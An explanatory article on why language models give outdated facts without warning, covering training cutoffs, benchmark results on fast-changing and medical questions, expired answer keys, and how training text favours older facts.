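# Stale knowledge in language models: why they give outdated facts without warning

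## What is a stale answer?

A stale answer is one that was once true but no longer is. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give stale answers as fluently as correct ones. For example, an older model asked who governs Pennsylvania may name Tom Wolf and give no hint that the answer is out of date. Wolf was governor from January 2015 to January 2023, and Josh Shapiro has held the office since. Stale answers arise because a model learns its facts from text that ends at a certain date, and people then question it for months or years afterwards.

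### Where a model's facts come from

Given some text, a language model computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, and it writes by picking likely tokens one after another. Developers train it in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run the model over a vast collection of documents and repeatedly adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The model learns facts through these adjustments, without developers entering them individually. If thousands of pages name Tom Wolf as Pennsylvania's governor, the model tends to produce his name when somebody asks who the governor is. A model's stored knowledge is whatever it can state from its parameters alone, without documents or search.

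In the second stage, post-training, developers turn this text predictor into an assistant by training it further, typically on sample conversations and judgements of which replies are better. Anthropic says its Claude Sonnet 5.5 model was pretrained and then given substantial post-training to make it an effective assistant. Post-training can add some facts, but much of it shapes how the model behaves, such as when it declines a request and whether it adds a caution to an answer.

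A model's training cutoff is the latest date its training text covers, as stated by its developer. It is only a rough guide to what the model knows. For Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, the pretraining text ended in September 2022, but some of the post-training data ran to July 2023. Anthropic publishes two dates for its models. *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the training data for Claude Haiku 4.5. *Claude Fable 5.1*, a documentation page that compares several models, gives Haiku 4.5 a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of February 2025, the date through which its knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". A model's knowledge of a particular subject may stop even earlier, at a date called its effective cutoff for that subject.

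The newest models are released with fairly recent knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a cutoff of April 30, 2026 for the company's most capable model, and Anthropic lists June 2026 for Fable 5.1, which it released on September 1. But a model's knowledge starts to age before its release and keeps aging while people use it. Anthropic has committed not to retire Fable 5.1 before September 2027, so customers will be able to use it at least fourteen months after its training data ends.

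One way newer information can still reach a trained model is through the system prompt, text that the company running a chatbot places before the user's first message. According to *System Prompts*, Anthropic has used it to supply the current date, among other things, on Claude's website and mobile apps. Anthropic's updates to this prompt do not apply to the API, which other companies use to build their own products on the model, so those companies have to supply the date themselves.

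The other way is a search tool, which lets the model send a query to a search engine and use the results in its reply. Search is a separate component, and Anthropic's *Models overview* explains how to check whether a given model accepts the tool and notes that a customer's administrator can disable it. The model, or the product around it, chooses whether to look something up or answer from stored knowledge, a choice called the search decision. System prompts and searches both give the model fresh text for one conversation without changing its parameters. If that text does not contain the fact in question, the model can still answer with the old fact it has stored.

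### The outdated fact and the missing warning

A reply that gives only Wolf's name has two faults. The fact is outdated, and it comes without a warning that it may have changed and that the reader should check it.

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 70B an indirect question about whether manufacturing workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood need intervention. By their measurement, this Meta model's knowledge ends around October 2023. The model answered from American workplace standards, which set higher and less protective thresholds. It left out that the European Union had made 15 its limit in February 2024, and it gave no sign that its information might be old. An EU limit does not replace an American standard, so the answer may not have been stale for a reader in Ohio, but a factory doctor in Poland would have come away with the wrong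 threshold. The doctor would also have had little reason to be suspicious, because the question contains no "now" or "latest" to mark it as time-sensitive, meaning that the correct answer depends on when somebody asks.

Either fault can occur without the other. Suppose the model replies that Tom Wolf was governor according to text from 2022, that an election was due that November, and that the reader should look up the result. The stored fact is just as old, but the reader spends a minute checking it instead of forming a false belief.

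The reverse case, a correct answer given without caution, is easier to overlook. A model with text up to June 2026 is right if it names Josh Shapiro as governor of Pennsylvania in October 2026. But the state elects its governor in November 2026, and if Shapiro leaves office in January 2027, the same answer becomes false without any change in the model. Anyone who scores only the accuracy of the October answer will count it as a success and learn nothing about whether the model would have warned that its answer might be out of date.

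This is also why a model's willingness to admit ignorance is weaker evidence than it looks. Pęzik and colleagues asked many models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and told them to write "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer. They then looked for the dates at which each model's accuracy dropped. On questions about events after each model's last drop, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95%, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B declined 32%, and Google's small Gemma 3-4B declined about 13%. These models are from 2025 and newer ones have replaced several of them, but the spread shows how differently models can behave at the edge of their knowledge.

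But most of those questions concern single events, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel in December 2024. A model whose training text ended earlier has learned no answer to that, right or wrong. A question about the governor of Pennsylvania is different because the model has learned an answer that is now out of date. A model could decline nearly every question about recent events and still name Wolf without expressing doubt.

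### Changed since the cutoff, or old already

Facts can become outdated in different ways. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples that look alike, both from the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, whose cutoff it puts at September 2022. The model named Wolf as the governor of Pennsylvania in 2024 and Thomas Tuchel as the coach of the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026.

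Wolf was the correct answer when the training text ended. Shapiro won the election on November 8, 2022 and took office as governor on January 17, 2023. Even careful use of text from before September 2022 could not have produced Shapiro as the answer, because he had not yet been elected.

The answer "Tuchel" was already out of date when the training text ended in September 2022. Tuchel had left Paris Saint-Germain more than twenty months earlier, on December 29, 2020. Mauricio Pochettino took over in January 2021 and stayed until July 2022, when Christophe Galtier replaced him.

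The correct answer for 2026 is Luis Enrique, who was appointed in July 2023, too late to appear in Llama 2's pretraining text. If the model's knowledge had been current at its cutoff, it would have answered "Galtier", which is also wrong for 2026. The Tuchel answer is therefore outdated for two reasons. The correct answer changed after the cutoff, and the model's knowledge was already out of date at the cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues assume in their formal set-up that a model encodes facts as they stood at its cutoff, but their Tuchel example shows that this is only roughly true.

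The two lags have different remedies. When a fact changed after the cutoff, the developer needs to train on newer text, add search to the product, or include a warning in the reply. If the fact changed before the cutoff, the newer answer already existed, and better use of the training text might have been enough.

Even when a fact changes after the cutoff, the change can be predictable beforehand, as it was in Wolf's case. Pennsylvania bars a governor from a third consecutive term, Wolf was in his second, and the parties had chosen their candidates to succeed him in May 2022, four months before the cutoff. The question specified 2024, so there was enough information to warn that Wolf would no longer be governor, although the new governor's name was not yet available.

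### Five states of an answer

Elbadry and colleagues based a classification on dates like these. They collected 1,342 facts about heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies from Wikidata, an open database that records when people took up and left their posts. From these facts they wrote 3,511 questions, each about a year between 2010 and 2026, and asked six models to answer them. A program then matched each reply against the list of everyone who had held the post or owned the company. It sorted the replies by when the named holder's time ended and whether the correct holder for that year took over before or after the model's cutoff.

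| State | What the model names | Correct holder took over after the cutoff? | Example from Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | The right holder | No | Head of the Bank of England in 2014: Carney, which is right |
| Anachronism | A holder who had gone before the cutoff | No | Owner of the computer maker Dynabook in 2020: Toshiba (correct: Sharp) |
| Stale-recall | A holder who had gone before the cutoff | Yes | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026: Tuchel (correct: Luis Enrique) |
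| Obsolete-current | The holder at the cutoff, since replaced | Yes | Governor of Pennsylvania in 2024: Wolf (correct: Shapiro) |
| Confabulation | Somebody who appears nowhere in the list of holders | Yes | Coach of the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva in 2026: Bilić (correct: Jelavić) |

The paper defines "stale-recall" in two ways that do not quite match. The main text describes it as retrieving "a holder that was correct during training", which most naturally means the holder at the cutoff and so fits Wolf. The sorting rule in the appendix requires that the holder's time ended before the cutoff, which fits Tuchel and excludes Wolf. The two agree if "during training" means any moment that the training text covers, but a reader who sees only the first wording will probably put Wolf in the wrong row. The counts are based on the appendix rule.

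Wolf, Tuchel and Toshiba are all stale answers in the ordinary sense. Anachronism is a looser category, because its only test is whether the named holder had left before the cutoff. It would also include an answer that is too new for its question, such as naming somebody who took over in 2015, and left before the cutoff, when the question is about 2012.

Llama 2 gave 190 stale-recall answers and 165 obsolete-current ones, and the totals across all six models are 454 and 396. So when the correct holder took over after the cutoff and the model named a real predecessor, that predecessor had already left by the cutoff slightly more than half the time, which means the Tuchel example is not unusual. The proportion may not hold for the largest current systems, since the six models have between 2 and 9 billion parameters and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024.

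The five states in the table cover less than half of Llama 2's replies. Another 1,611 replies, outside these states, were wrong answers to questions whose correct holder predates the cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues used these only to balance the data for their later experiments. The table also can't show whether the model would warn that an answer might be outdated, because the researchers cut every reply off at 25 tokens, which leaves room for little more than a name.

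### Expired answers and invented ones

Confabulation means giving an answer that was never true. Llama 2 named Bilić as the coach of NK Lokomotiva, but his name is not on the club's list of coaches. Elbadry and colleagues object that existing classifications of model errors group such inventions with outdated facts as "factual fabrication". The objection seems fair, because what helps with one problem often does little for the other.

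When an answer has expired, a reply can give the date on which it was right and warn that it may have changed. The old name also helps the reader find the new one, since a search for Tom Wolf's successor leads to Shapiro. The same treatment makes an invented answer more misleading, because writing that Bilić coached the club "as of 2022" and that this may have changed implies that he once did coach it. It is better for the model to decline to answer, which is called abstention, or to search for the club's coach without using the name.

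Methods for catching errors split along the same line. One common check puts the same question to a model several times and treats disagreement among the replies as a sign of invention. Elbadry and colleagues point out that a model will return the same outdated name on every attempt, so the check rates a stale answer as reliable. (They also trained small classifiers on the models' internal activity, which could tell the two kinds of error apart.)

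Their count of inventions, 864 for Llama 2 alone, is probably somewhat too high. The program treated any ambiguous name as no match, and it counted an answer with no match as a confabulation if the correct holder took the post after the cutoff. A gap in Wikidata's list of past coaches would also make an expired answer look like an invention. Telling the two apart requires a record of everyone who ever held the post. A person reading a chatbot's reply doesn't have that record, so a confident answer naming Tuchel looks the same as one naming Bilić.

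## How often do models answer from memory with outdated facts?

The rate depends on how quickly the facts in a subject change and how long after the model's effective cutoff someone asks (the time gap). In results from February 2026, the best models without search correctly answered slightly under half of a set of questions whose answers change quickly. On medical guidelines, GPT-5 picked an outdated recommendation about 15% of the time. Researchers have measured accuracy much more often than whether models warn that an answer may be outdated, and several of their tests don't allow the model to give a warning.

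### News quizzes and FreshQA

In June 2022, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues began testing models on the week's news for *RealTime QA* (2022). Every Saturday they took about 30 multiple-choice questions from CNN, USA Today and The Week quizzes and immediately ran several models on them. Over the first year's 1,470 questions, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 44.9% correctly from stored knowledge alone. It answered 66.5% correctly when given recent news articles before the question, and 43.9% when given passages from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia instead.

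Even 44.9% is flattering. A model can guess among options, and roughly a tenth of the questions concern old facts. One of them mentioned that Microsoft had just retired Internet Explorer and asked in what year the browser first appeared. When GPT-3 had to write the answer itself, it matched the correct one 15.3% of the time from memory and 34.6% with the news articles. The researchers, using Google, got 96.7% on a sample of 300 of the multiple-choice questions. Their program simply took the option to which GPT-3 gave the highest probability, so the multiple-choice scores contain no information about warnings. (Systems with search have improved a lot since then. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) puts the best scores on RealTime QA at roughly 60% in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024.)

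A news quiz mixes facts that have changed with events that have simply happened. Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, separated questions by how fast their answers change. Their test, FreshQA, has 600 questions in four classes:

- Never-changing questions, such as what breed of dog Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping.
- Slow-changing questions, whose answers typically change over several years, such as how many vehicle models Tesla offers.
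- Fast-changing questions, whose answers typically change within a year, such as what Brad Pitt's most recent film is.
- False-premise questions, which contain a mistake that the model has to point out. One asks for the text of Donald Trump's first tweet in 2022, a year in which he did not tweet.

The researchers left out anything likely to change more than once a week, and they committed to updating the answers regularly. They graded every reply in two ways. Relaxed grading required only that the main answer be correct, while strict grading also required everything else in the reply to be true and up to date.

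The first tests took place on April 26, 2023, 19 months after GPT-4's stated cutoff of September 2021. Under relaxed grading, GPT-4 correctly answered 69.0% of the questions whose answers never change, 35.2% of the slow-changing ones and 14.4% of the fast-changing ones. Increasing model size did little to improve accuracy on fast-changing questions. Google's PaLM scored 0.8% with 8 billion parameters and 2.4% with 540 billion.

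GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored similarly on the fast-changing questions, at 14.4% and 10.4%, but GPT-4 declined to answer 60% of them and ChatGPT declined 16%. Neither kind of grading gives credit for declining. GPT-4 therefore gave a wrong answer to about a quarter of the questions, and ChatGPT to about three quarters. For someone worried about stale answers, these error rates matter far more than the scores.

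Strict grading is also a poor way to assess warnings, because it can count them as faults. When asked how many countries belong to the United Nations, a model replied that there were 193 as of its knowledge cutoff in September 2021. The number was still right, but the reply failed on the grounds that it left unclear whether the information was current. The same caveat passed in a reply about the first footballer to score 100 international goals, since that fact can't change. The rule therefore rejects the caveat where a reader might need it. In another example, the automatic grader marked a reply incorrect even though it correctly stated that no cryptocurrency was worth more than Bitcoin as of September 2021, added that rankings can change, and pointed to two websites with current figures.

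On slow-changing questions, GPT-4's score fell from 35.2% under relaxed grading to 4.0% under strict grading. Vu and colleagues attribute the drop in its overall score mainly to refusals and outdated answers, many of which opened with the cutoff caveat. Strict grading makes sense for measuring whether a model can supply current facts, but a model that learned to warn more often could score lower under it.

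### Newer models, and facts that certainly changed

*LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) tested newer models on the latest version of FreshQA without internet access. The table shows some of the results alongside the relaxed scores from 2023.

| Model | Results from | All questions | Fast-changing questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | April 2023 | 41.4% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 46.4% | 14.4% |
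| GPT-4.1 | February 2026 | 65.7% | 34.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | February 2026 | 61.0% | 40.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | February 2026 | 70.8% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | 74.3% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | 72.2% | 47.4% |

The improvement is large, but some of it may not come from better models. A model tested soon after its cutoff will score higher than a similar one tested 19 months after its cutoff. Grading also differed, since Vu and colleagues judged replies by hand and Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1. Zhang and colleagues also argue that FreshQA's answers often change slowly and predictably, so a strong model can work many of them out. On their own questions, written from news of November and December 2025, the same recent models scored between 10% and 21.5% without search. Some of their correct answers were informed guesses. For example, several models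 named the CIA as the agency behind a strike on a Venezuelan dock, apparently because of its long history of covert operations abroad.

GPT-5.2 missed a little over half of the fast-changing questions. The published scores don't separate those misses into stale answers, made-up answers and refusals, which is a serious omission given the comparison of GPT-4 with ChatGPT. All the models in the table now have successors, so current scores may well be higher.

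Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, came closer to counting stale answers directly. They collected 225 facts that changed after February 16, 2026, the latest cutoff any developer had stated for the models they studied. For example, Enrique Lores replaced Alex Chriss as chief executive of PayPal on March 1. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, answered 103 open questions and got 24 right. It could get some right because a few of the changes, such as a company's quarterly revenue, are partly predictable.

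The researchers also showed models a claim, sometimes with the old value and sometimes with the new one, and asked whether it was accurate. The models could reply that they were unable to verify it. Excluding those replies, Luna was right in 55.7% of its verdicts from memory, and the other models were right in 45.7% to 58.4% of theirs. A model that called every claim accurate would score about 50%, so these verdicts were of little use. Some models did reply that they could not verify claims. GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, gave a verdict on 194 claims from memory and on 385 when it could search.

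Models differ widely in how often they endorse an old fact. In a separate test on 50 athletes who had changed clubs in 2026, Google's Gemma 4 31B confirmed the former club 25 times. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did so in 5 of 30 usable replies, and Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B did so once in 50. Qwen3-8B came out in 2025 and can't have learned about the transfers, so its count is probably low because it rejected or declined nearly everything.

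Most prompts required the model to choose from a fixed set of verdicts, including "cannot verify". When Walters and colleagues compared this with free prose, again without search, requiring a verdict lowered Luna's rate of endorsing false claims by 17.5 percentage points. People who use a chatbot rarely offer it such an option, so stale endorsements are probably more common in ordinary conversation than in the study.

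### Knowing when a fact was true

A model could give fewer stale answers, or at least label them, if it stored its facts with their dates. In *EvolveBench*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on facts tied to dates about countries, companies, athletes and organisations. They took the facts from Wikidata, replaced muddled records of athletes' careers with data from the sports site Sofascore, and treated the end of 2024 as the present. They asked each question in three wordings and counted an answer only if it matched the correct one exactly. The test covers five abilities with two tasks each, and GPT-4o did best overall.

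| Ability | The two tasks | GPT-4o's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition | Name the holder of a post on a given day; over a given period | 72.0 and 75.8 |
| Awareness | Answer despite a passage from a later time; from an earlier time | 57.3 and 61.8 |
| Trustworthiness | Write "Unknown" for a date before the records begin; for a date in the future | 98.2 and 99.4 |
| Understanding | Handle a date given in figures; a date given through an event, such as Obama's presidency | 79.7 and 75.0 |
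| Reasoning | Put two events in order; add a number of days to a date and name the holder | 95.1 and 44.7 |

Zhu and colleagues report an average of 79.36 for GPT-4o, but this covers only the first nine of the ten tasks. It leaves out date arithmetic, on which every model did worse than on recalling facts by date. The average over all ten tasks is 75.9.

Recall depended heavily on the subject. Across models, the average score was 80 for heads of state, 56 for companies, 43 for athletes and 26 for organisations. The researchers suggest that public sources have less complete dates for company posts and club transfers. A good score on presidents and prime ministers, the usual examples in this field, is therefore weak evidence that a model can name a trade association's chair. Most of the questions are about past dates, so a wrong answer can also be too recent.

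The task about future dates comes closest to testing caution. Llama 3 8B wrote "Unknown" for only 2% of questions about a date in 2050, although nobody could answer most of them. Qwen2.5-7B wrote "Unknown" 98% of the time, even though it recalled only about a third of the facts on the cognition tasks, so a model can do well on this task while recalling few facts. But the date makes it obvious that a question about 2050 is hard to answer, and a question about today's chief executive has no such clue. The scoring also checks only for the name or the word "Unknown", so EvolveBench doesn't measure how often models warn that an answer may be outdated.

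### Medicine

Medical guidelines make outdated answers easy to study because each version is dated. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, tested models on 363 multiple-choice questions based on the differences between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 treatment guideline. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, which have later training data, all scored over 90%. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 2 13B, whose cutoffs fall before June 2023, scored much lower.

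The study concludes that the dates of the training text, not just the size of the model, explain the gain. That seems plausible, but the comparison doesn't fully establish it. The models with later cutoffs also come from later generations, and Llama 3.3 70B has five times as many parameters as Llama 2 13B. A cleaner test would compare two models that differ only in the dates of their training text. The results cover only accuracy, so they don't show whether the models warned that their answers might be outdated.

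Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) covered far more guidelines in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. They searched a public archive of medical papers for guidelines, linked successive versions from the same organisation on the same topic, and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about what had changed. One such series is the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity's treatment advice, which changed as new drugs arrived. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong ones and "I don't know". The table gives the shares of current, outdated and "I don't know" answers for six of the fourteen models. The remaining answers were other wrong options or unusable replies.

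| Model | Current | Outdated | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 36.7% |
| MedGemma 27B (Google's medical model) | 53.7% | 15.6% | 24.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.6% | 27.1% | 3.6% |

GPT-4o looks the safest, with half as many outdated answers as GPT-5, largely because it answered fewer questions. When it chose one of the four medical options, 14% of its choices were outdated, against 17% for GPT-5. The gap would be much wider if GPT-4o had answered "I don't know" mainly on questions where its knowledge was old. A person who asked it all 721 questions would still get fewer outdated recommendations than from GPT-5, but would also get no answer to many questions that the model might have got right.

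Guan and colleagues also grouped accuracy by the year of the newest guideline. Accuracy declined gradually for more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at the models' cutoffs, whereas the COVID-19 study found a steep difference. Both findings may be right, since a COVID-19 guideline received enormous attention as soon as it appeared, while an ordinary update on obesity or arthritis may take years to spread through other texts. The cutoff also can't explain many of the outdated answers in Guan and colleagues' larger study. Its newest guidelines date from 2008 to 2026, so some of the changes had been in print for over a decade.

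Models were even worse at recalling what earlier guidelines had recommended. When the question named the older guideline's year, accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level on the current version. The researchers also took a recommendation and asked models, for every year from 2000 to 2026, whether they agreed with it under the guideline then in force. The answer should switch once, in the year of the update. GPT-5 switched at the right point in 3.6% of cases, and in 78.2% its answers followed no coherent pattern. A model that can't reliably match advice to its year would struggle to write a useful warning such as "this was the advice in 2018".

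These are again multiple-choice questions, so the study records how often a model declined and has no measure of warnings.

### Workplace safety and software

The only evidence on workplace safety is one answer from Llama 3.1 70B about lead in workers' blood, which Pęzik and colleagues found contained older limits and no warning. They used it to illustrate the risk, and a single example can't show how often models give such answers.

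Their main test, the 1,713 questions about news events, can't show how often models warn that an answer may be outdated, because its prompt told each model to "generate only the answer, no additional comments". It does show that a model that declines most questions about recent events can also decline many about earlier ones. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 28.7% of questions about events before February 2023, 46.8% of those about the next 22 months, and 95% of those about events after its last drop in accuracy. Grok-4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, declined 6.5% of questions about events before its first drop and 77.0% of those about events after its last. So Claude Sonnet 4's high rate reflects a general reluctance to answer as well as some ability to recognize where its knowledge ends.

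Programmers meet the same problem when a model suggests a deprecated function, one that a software library's maintainers advise against using and may later remove. In January 2022, for example, the maintainers of the Python library pandas deprecated a popular function for adding rows to a table, and in April 2023 they removed it. A model that learned from older code may still suggest the function, and the program will then crash under a current version of pandas.

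*LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) examined code completion, where a model continues code that a programmer has begun. All the models in the study had trouble with deprecated functions, to a degree that depended partly on the existing code and partly on how the library had changed. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones. The study doesn't report how often the models gave warnings. A completion contains only code, so a warning would most naturally appear as a comment in the code or a message from the editor. Programmers can spot some outdated answers more easily than patients or doctors can, because a removed function fails visibly when the program runs.

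### Answer keys also expire

All these measurements need a list of correct answers, and that list can itself go out of date. SelfAware, a test from 2023, gives China as the world's most populous country. A model that answers "India", which is now correct, loses a point.

In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked five widely used tests of factual accuracy for outdated answer keys. They picked out the time-sensitive questions in each test, looked up current answers with an automatic search, and compared these with the official keys as of July 19, 2025. They then ran eight models and counted how often an answer matched the current fact but not the key.

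| Test | Released | Expired keys among time-sensitive questions | Current answers marked wrong, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37.1% | 9.2% to 19.9% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 63.8% | 7.6% to 17.1% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24.2% | 9.5% to 24.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 36.9% | 8.1% to 23.1% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28.3% | 10.5% to 22.5% |

GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate on four of the five tests. On Natural Questions, nearly a quarter of its answers to time-sensitive questions were correct but marked wrong because the answer key was old. These rates cover only time-sensitive questions, so the effect on a model's total score is smaller.

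These figures are rough. People who checked a sample of the automatic search results judged 89.5% of them faithful to the evidence found, and a faulty lookup can make a correct benchmark answer look outdated. The 64% disagreement for BoolQ is particularly hard to accept because its questions have yes-or-no answers, and random answers would disagree with the facts only about half the time. This suggests that errors in the lookup or the matching inflated the count, although some of the benchmark's answers are surely outdated.

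An outdated answer key can also cause a stale answer to be marked correct. In BoolQ, each question comes with a supporting passage, and many of those passages are as old as the key. Qwen2.5-7B's answers agreed with current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than with the key when the model answered without the passage, but agreed with the key 12.2 points more often when it had the passage. Ranking models by the official score would then favor the one that repeats the old text most faithfully.

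Keeping the answer key current, as Vu and colleagues set out to do with FreshQA, takes continual work. Zhang and colleagues avoid most of that work by writing new questions from recent news and excluding any whose answer might change. But this removes the questions whose once-correct answers could have become outdated.

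## Why does training favour older facts and teach no warning?

Training favours older facts mainly because people have had more time to write about them. It rarely teaches models to warn that a fact may be outdated, probably because an answer is usually still true when somebody grades it. The evidence for the first cause is good, although much of it comes from older models. The second is a hypothesis that nobody seems to have tested directly.

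The first cause needs explaining, as Llama 2's answer about Paris Saint-Germain's coach shows. The answer was Tuchel, although the model's pretraining text almost certainly included the names of the two coaches who followed him.

### More pages name the predecessor

Suppose a minister serves for six years, and a successor has been in office for four months when the training text ends. If 100 pages a month name whoever holds the post, 7,200 pages name the predecessor and 400 name the successor. About 95% of the mentions are then out of date, although every page was right when written.

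Pretraining turns such counts into probabilities. If the words before the name were identical on all 7,600 pages, the best fit would give the predecessor a probability of 7,200/7,600, or 0.947. A chatbot that always picks the most likely name would give the predecessor's every time. Later training text corrects this only slowly. With two years of pages about the successor, the predecessor would still have 75% of the mentions, and the two would have equal mentions only after six years.

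Asking for the "current" minister helps little, because journalists also called the predecessor "current" at the time. Words such as "former" and "replaced" are more useful because pages that report the handover show which minister came first, but those pages are a small part of the total.

Including a year in the question can help more. If the training text ends on December 31, its final year has 800 pages about the predecessor and 400 about the successor, so matching that year cuts the old name's share from 95% to 67%, which is still a majority. People also tend to ask about a year after the training text ends, which few or no pages cover.

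Most text doesn't state the year it was written. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) found that about 3.9% of the sentences in a large news collection mentioned any year between 2010 and 2018, and 2.1% mentioned the year the article appeared. At the 2.1% rate, if each of the successor's 400 pages names the minister in one sentence, only about eight of those sentences would include the year of publication. A model can sometimes infer the date from other details on the page, but *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that it may conflate several versions of a fact when the text has no clear dates.

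Dhingra and colleagues trained Google's T5 models on news from 2010 to 2018 and had them fill in blanks such as the name of the Federal Reserve's chair. The version trained without dates named Janet Yellen, who had led the Fed for four of those years, rather than Jerome Powell, who had led it for the last eleven months. This resembles the example of the two ministers.

Other answers from the same model don't fit so neatly. It named Theresa May as head of the British government, although David Cameron had held the office for more than twice as long during those years. For New York City it named Michael Bloomberg, although Bill de Blasio had served longer in that period. Dhingra and colleagues conclude that the model often picks the more common or newsworthy name. So what matters is how much people wrote about each holder, and years in office are only a rough guide to that. (Putting the year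 in front of each training text raised the model's overall score from 26.6 to 28.2 out of 100, which suggests that missing dates were part of the problem.)

Training data also favours newer facts in some ways. Dhingra and colleagues note that the web contains more recent documents than old ones, because it keeps growing and people update old pages. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "recency bias" in which models do worse on history that people seldom discuss today. Training therefore seems to favour facts from a few years before the cutoff rather than the oldest ones, since a lot of text already existed by then and people had time to copy and repeat it.

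Models may learn old medical advice without learning when it applied, which would explain two findings that seem to conflict. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of legal questions, describes earlier research in which eight models did much worse on medical questions that required an up-to-date verdict, and it links their outdated answers to training text full of older literature. But Guan and colleagues found that models were bad at recalling superseded guidelines when the question named the year. A model that hadn't learned when the advice applied could give 2015's advice to someone who asks what to do today, but fail to give it to someone who asks what doctors recommended in 2015.

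### Old copies in new web crawls

In the example of the ministers, each page counts once. In practice, training text can contain many copies of an old page, which can make a model's effective cutoff much earlier than its stated one.

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) developed a way to estimate a model's effective cutoffs without access to its training text. It uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A model that gave every token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10. The researchers collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They computed a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version, averaged the results for each month after dropping the most extreme values, and took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

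The Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J models best fitted versions of Wikipedia from around March 2020, which matched the date of the Wikipedia copy in their training text. RedPajama's training text included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model best fitted versions from mid-2019.

To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched public training sets for text that resembled the Wikipedia articles and matched each find to the closest monthly version. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training text came from versions before 2023. They identified two reasons:

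- New crawls contain old pages. Much of the training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive that repeatedly copies large parts of the web. A crawl from 2023 includes many Wikipedia texts that date back as far as 2016, partly because other websites host copies. The developers of one Falcon model had excluded Wikipedia's own site, and copies still got in.
- Deduplication misses near-copies. Developers try to remove repeated documents, but their programs can overlook two versions that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. An article that has existed for years can therefore appear many times in old versions and once in its newest.

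Removing duplicates can also make a model's knowledge older. Pythia's training set included its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times by design. Cheng and colleagues found that a version of Pythia trained on deduplicated text, without the extra copies, had an earlier effective cutoff.

The result was different for *New York Times* articles grouped by month of publication. The models' perplexity on these began to rise in early 2020, about when their web text ended. A newspaper publishes most articles once, whereas Wikipedia editors keep revising the same page, so old versions compete with new ones mainly on Wikipedia. Pages that list who holds a post are also revised repeatedly.

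The method uses the lowest perplexity to find the version of Wikipedia a model fits best, but a model that fits the 2019 version best may still know some facts from 2022. The effective cutoff therefore reflects the typical date of a model's Wikipedia knowledge more than the latest date.

These models are now old, but the gap persisted in somewhat newer ones. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to five models with a cutoff of December 2023 and found gaps ranging from three to more than five years. The last column of the table comes from their own test, in which they had each model continue phrases such as "In 2021 there" and recorded the first year for which "is", "are" or "will" was more likely than "was" or "were".

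| Model | Best-fitting Wikipedia month | Months before the cutoff | Year implied by verb tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | November 2020 | 37 | 2022 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | May 2019 | 55 | 2022 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | May 2019 | 55 | 2022 |
| OLMo2 1B | October 2018 | 62 | 2023 |
| OLMo2 7B | September 2018 | 63 | 2024 |

The Wikipedia versions end in April 2023, which can explain at most eight months of any gap.

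Van Adrichem and colleagues treat the gaps as errors in estimating the training cutoff. Across 13 models, the Wikipedia method missed the cutoff by an average of 2.71 years and verb tense missed it by 0.85, so verb tense is clearly the better guide to when the training text ended. But Cheng and colleagues were measuring the date of the Wikipedia text a model had mostly learned from, and their explanation predicts a large gap between that date and the cutoff. A model can use the present tense for 2023 even if most of the Wikipedia pages it learned from were written in 2018.

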